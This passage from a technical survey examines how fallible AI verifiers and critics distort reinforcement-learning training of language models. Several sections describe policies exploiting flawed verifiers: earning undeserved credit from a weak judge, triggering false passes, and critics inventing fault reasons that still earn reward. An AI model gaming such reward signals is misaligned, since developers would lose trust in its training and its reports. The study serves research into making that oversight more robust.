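Xi and colleagues solved part of the problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only if its verdict on the original answer is right, so a false alarm earns nothing even if the revised answer is still correct. In the second, the critic also earns a reward when the revision is right, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its first-stage behaviour. They report gains for Qwen2.5-7B of 9.02% on the types of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

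This method has the most direct measurements of false alarms in this section. Xi and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy separately on right and wrong answers, and counted how often a right answer became wrong after the critique. In the arithmetic experiments, the first stage made the critic more accurate on both kinds of answer, and the full method turned fewer right answers wrong and corrected more wrong ones than the three simpler rewards did.

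Neither stage checks whether the fault the critic describes exists. A critic that correctly calls an answer wrong but invents the reason earns the full verdict reward, and it also earns the revision reward if the other model finds the real error by itself. The verdict reward already penalises false alarms on right answers, and adding R_meta to it would also penalise invented faults in wrong ones.

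## How can training be protected from a verifier that still errs?

Even a well-trained verifier will sometimes make a false claim, so a training system needs ways to limit the damage. Some protections act before the verifier writes anything, some act between its critique and the policy's next step, and the rest adjust the training update.

### Giving the verifier the right evidence

Kumar and colleagues tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on what its prompt contains. In one experiment, three judges decided whether source documents supported 1,100 claims. The experiment measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Even the most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times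 as much as the cheapest, scored far lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

The wrong kind of evidence can make a judge worse. In a test on news summaries, one judge looked for errors in 632 sentences after reading different material:

| Material in the judge's prompt | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 80% | 0.565 |
| Summary and a reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
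| Summary and the news article | 31% | 0.769 |
| Summary, article and reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary was correct, but it was only one of many acceptable summaries. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because their content happened to be missing from the reference. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped even more than the source did (0.919 against 0.852). This suggests giving a mathematics verifier the final answer but being careful with a worked solution, since the policy may have used a different valid method.

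Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence of the source for each fault also reduced false complaints, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors it found fell by only half a percentage point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging made it less accurate. Both results come from single runs with one judge.

The verifier in Guided Verifier has the deciding evidence but can misread it, as in the baseball example. Requiring it to cite a region of the picture for each objection might help, but Kumar and colleagues tested only text.

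### Hiding the verifier's past comments

Sun and colleagues hide the verifier's earlier comments from it to keep it from approving a step just because the policy took its advice. They tested this rule against versions that kept earlier verifier responses in the context. Accuracy peaked at 0.75 with the comments hidden, and at 0.70 and 0.71 in the other versions. This supports the rule, but the comparison measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the verifier approved fewer false claims. The shorter prompt may have helped in other ways.

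The separation is also incomplete, because a false claim still reaches the verifier's next prompt if the policy repeats it. Even with the comment hidden, the same model can misread the same image twice. The models in the medical-image experiment accepted most of their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

Hiding a verifier's past comments from it may sometimes lead it to drop a correct objection. In the circle problem, a verifier twice flagged an unjustified assumption, then accepted it when the solver repeated it. Seeing its earlier objections might have kept the verifier consistent.

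### Asking for critiques only after failure

A false alarm does the most damage when the policy was right. If an answer key has already shown that an attempt is wrong, the critique can't spoil a right answer. If we apply the earlier break-even condition to whole answers, the error rate e is 1 for these attempts, so the term for spoiled work, (1 − e)a, is zero.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, built a training method that works this way. The policy makes a group of attempts at each problem, and an answer check determines what happens next:

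- If some attempts are right and some are wrong, the system applies ordinary GRPO without a critique.
- If all are right, it makes no update.
- If all are wrong, a feedback model summarises the main fault and how to fix it, and the policy makes a new group of attempts with that summary in its context.

The last step repeats until an attempt succeeds or the turns run out. If the new group contains both right and wrong attempts, the system applies GRPO to it. If every new attempt is right, a separate update favours the new attempts over the previous failed ones. If no attempt succeeds, the system makes no update, so a false critique in that case wastes computation but doesn't change the policy.

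Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems. It averaged 46.26% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.58% when trained with ordinary GRPO. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts at hard problems, which ordinary GRPO did not include.

Some false alarms can still get through. The check also rejects correct answers that are in the wrong format, so the feedback model may look for a mathematical error that isn't there. When an attempt's answer is wrong, the critique can still reject a correct step. If the policy accepts an invented rule but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the steps that contain the rule.

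### How flawed critiques can still help

Critique-GRPO (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*) also asks for revisions only when every first attempt at a problem has failed. Before building it, the researchers took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and gave it different kinds of feedback on the training problems it had failed in all four attempts, about 29% of the total. The model produced at least one successful revision for 7% of these problems when told only that its solution was wrong, and for 55% when given step-by-step critiques. Only 60% of those critiques counted as valid, which suggests that a fairly unreliable critic can be useful when there are no correct answers it could spoil.

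During training, the system mixes some revised attempts with the originals, preferring correct revisions. It then updates the policy as if it had written each revision from the question, without the critique. This should reduce dependence on the critic at test time, but a false claim in a successful revision also becomes part of the policy's unaided reasoning.

With Qwen3-8B, the method scored about 4.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO across eight tasks. It also beat GRPO by 3.25 points in Li and colleagues' comparison, but in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two smaller Qwen3 models performed worse after training with it than before.

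Critique-GRPO loses much of its protection when no answer key is available, because the critic's verdict then determines both the reward and whether the attempts count as failures. If the critic misreads a picture and rejects every correct attempt, the system will prompt the policy to revise all of them, and then reward the revisions that match the misreading.

An answer key can show that an attempt failed, but not where the error is. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* tested a critic on failed mathematics solutions without giving it the reference answer. Another model, which had the answer, judged between 73% and 81% of the errors flagged by the critic to be valid.

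The paper's training method, CriticOPD, therefore gives the critic the answer. The policy keeps its solution up to the last error the critic reports and rewrites the rest, then learns from the rewrite with the critique removed from its context. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.65% accuracy on six benchmarks with CriticOPD, compared with 50.08% after the same training without critiques. Showing the policy the answer instead of a critique gave a score 5.90 points lower than CriticOPD's, and below the 50.08% baseline, probably because the policy could state the answer without correcting its reasoning.

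### Repairing the reasoning behind a right answer

Critiquing only failures leaves another problem untouched, because a policy can reach the right answer with invented evidence. FaithRS, a system for questions about satellite and aerial images from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, tries to repair such reasoning without risking the answer. A 2-billion-parameter detector reads the image, the question, the response and the reference answer. Its verdict and the answer check then determine what the policy revises:

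| Detector reports a hallucination | Answer | What the policy revises |
|---|---|---|
| No | Right or wrong | Nothing |
| Yes | Wrong | Reasoning and answer |
| Yes | Right | Reasoning only |

Part of the reward penalises a revision that turns a right answer wrong. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 11.64 points for the smallest model, 5.90 for the middle one and 3.29 for the largest, although the largest model's score on one benchmark fell from 62.09% to 57.51%. Liu and colleagues report that revisions rarely made right answers wrong, but give no rate in the text.

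The gate protects the answer better than the reasoning. If the detector raises a false alarm about a right answer, the policy still has to rewrite sound reasoning, and may replace a true statement about the image with a false one. The detector also has far more influence on the reward than Guided Verifier's verifier does. Its judgements determine 40% of the reward, with 20% for the final response and 20% for the improvement from the first response to the final one.

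The improvement term gives half marks to a response that the detector finds clean from the start, because nothing changed, and full marks to one that it flags and then clears after revision. With right answers and full marks for everything else, the first response scores 0.9 and the second 1.0. In a group with four of each, the clean responses would have an advantage of −1, so the update would make them less likely. A false alarm that disappears after rewording would earn the same bonus as a real repair.

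During training, the hallucination rate fell in the final responses but stayed high in the first ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rate in first responses to the difficulty of the training problems. The bonus for repairs may also have contributed.

### Checking a complaint before acting on it

Without an answer key, the system can check the critique itself. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) does this for proofs of olympiad problems, without any training. One prompt has a model write and improve a solution. Another has it verify the solution and produce a "bug report" that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.

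An optional review step then examines each reported fault and deletes those that aren't real. This resembles meta-verification, but it corrects the critique before the solver uses it instead of training the verifier to write a better one. If the solver disagrees with a reported fault, it is instructed to clarify the disputed passage rather than change the argument. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times.

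With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without it, choosing the best of 32 solutions gave scores between 21.4% and 38.1%. The pipeline also includes several rounds of revision, so the comparison doesn't show how much the review step contributed. In Huang and Yang's experience, their verifier seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to gaps that a mathematician would accept, though they didn't measure either rate.

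A simple example shows why five passes and a review step work well together. Suppose each pass misses 30% of flawed solutions and rejects 5% of correct ones, and the passes err independently:

| Procedure | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30% | 95% |
| Five passes | 0.2% | 77% |
| Five passes, with a review of every complaint | 0.7% | 95% |

The last row assumes that the review overturns 80% of the false rejections and 10% of the true ones. The five passes reject nearly all the flawed solutions but also many correct ones, most of which the review recovers.

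If the verifier misses 30% of flawed solutions because it can't recognise those particular errors, it will miss them on all five passes, and the pipeline will accept 30% of flawed solutions instead of the 0.2% expected if errors were independent across passes. Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which tends to make repeated answers more alike.

### Why nine judges count as two

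Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent, but the gain can be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how two short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The right label for each item was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

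n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct labels.

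These were evaluation tasks without reinforcement learning, and the correlation will differ in other settings. In training, several judges could misread the same picture in the same way. Their agreement would make a false verdict look reliable, and the policy would receive that verdict on every attempt.

Requiring two reports from one judge to agree also helped little in Kumar and colleagues' revision experiments. When the policy acted only on faults that appeared in both a written report and a list of failed requirements, its responses met 89.3% of the requirements after three rounds. They met 89.9% when the policy was given only an instruction to revise, and about 92.6% when it acted on all the judge's complaints. The stricter rule probably discarded too many true complaints.

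### Correcting the update for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust its rewards to compensate. Let a be the share of right answers it rejects and d the share of wrong answers it approves. The signal factor from earlier is then J = 1 − a − d.

A **backward correction** replaces the verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

(v − d) / J

This makes the average reward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier. It requires knowing both error rates, and it increases random variation when J is small, because dividing by J then turns each verdict into a large positive or negative number.

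A **forward correction** instead reweights the verdicts so that the average update points in the right direction, even though it is smaller. It needs only a. One set of weights that does this is a for a pass and a − 1 for a fail. The table applies both corrections to the language-model verifier from MATH-500, with a = 0.162 and d = 0.336:

| Reward | Pass | Fail | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
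|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Backward correction | 1.32 | −0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.16 | −0.84 | 0 | −0.50 |

Only the difference between the last two columns affects the direction of learning. Under the forward correction, this difference is J, or 0.50, so training is slower but not biased. Gupta and Joshi note that both methods apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalisation would otherwise cancel it.

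Cai and colleagues estimated during training how often a rule-based checker rejected correct answers, by having a small model recheck about 10% of its rejections. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors that real checkers make, the correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A related method, which used error rates from a labelled sample, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

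Both corrections assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of approval. Hallucinations often break that assumption. For example, the verifier that always counts six baseballs approves only the wrong attempts. If its average error rates across the whole dataset match those in the table, the backward correction gives the wrong attempts a reward of 1.32 and the right ones −0.67, which widens the undeserved gap from 1 to about 2. Correcting the rewards for that picture properly would require the verifier's error rates on it, which nobody could calculate without knowing the right count.

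Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment with wrong labels, even when given the true error rates. Only rechecking the labels helped. According to the survey, neither correction has been tested on false passes that the policy can learn to trigger.

Occasionally using an exact checker partly protected training from those errors. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, with an exact check every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required a check every two steps. None of these methods affects errors that spread through the verifier's text, because a false critique stays in the policy's context whatever reward the attempt receives.

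### What to measure during training

A verifier's accuracy before training only roughly predicts its effect on the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, a much more accurate checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy changes. In a study of medical answers graded against written criteria, a weak judge gave the policy credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false alarms and false passes separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Checks during training would also show when the policy has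 improved so much that a fixed verifier starts to do more harm than good.

These measurements are easy to make for whole answers when there is a reliable key. Individual steps have to be labeled by someone, and the required sample can be large. In the earlier example, the break-even false-alarm rate for a policy with a 2% error rate was 1.4%. Measuring a rate that low to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,100 correct steps. The labels should also record whether each fault the verifier reports exists, because a correct verdict can come with an invented reason.

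To measure misguided correction, a developer could take a correct step that the verifier objected to and have the policy continue from that point 16 times with the critique and 16 times without it. If 12 of the continuations without the critique reach the right answer but only 4 of those with it do, the critique is harmful. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* used repeated continuations like these to measure the benefit of critiques on failed attempts. Running the same test on correct attempts would measure the damage. Rechecking can itself turn right answers wrong, so the developer could also compare the critique against a plain instruction to check the work, which would separate the critique's effect from that of rechecking.

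The policy also needs regular tests without its verifier. In Guided Verifier, the trained policy and verifier together scored 3.30 points higher on MathVerse than a policy trained with ordinary GRPO, which scored 47.77%. Testing the guided policy alone would help show how much of that lead comes from what it learned and how much from having the verifier present. If it scored 50% alone, for example, about two-thirds of the lead would come from what it learned.
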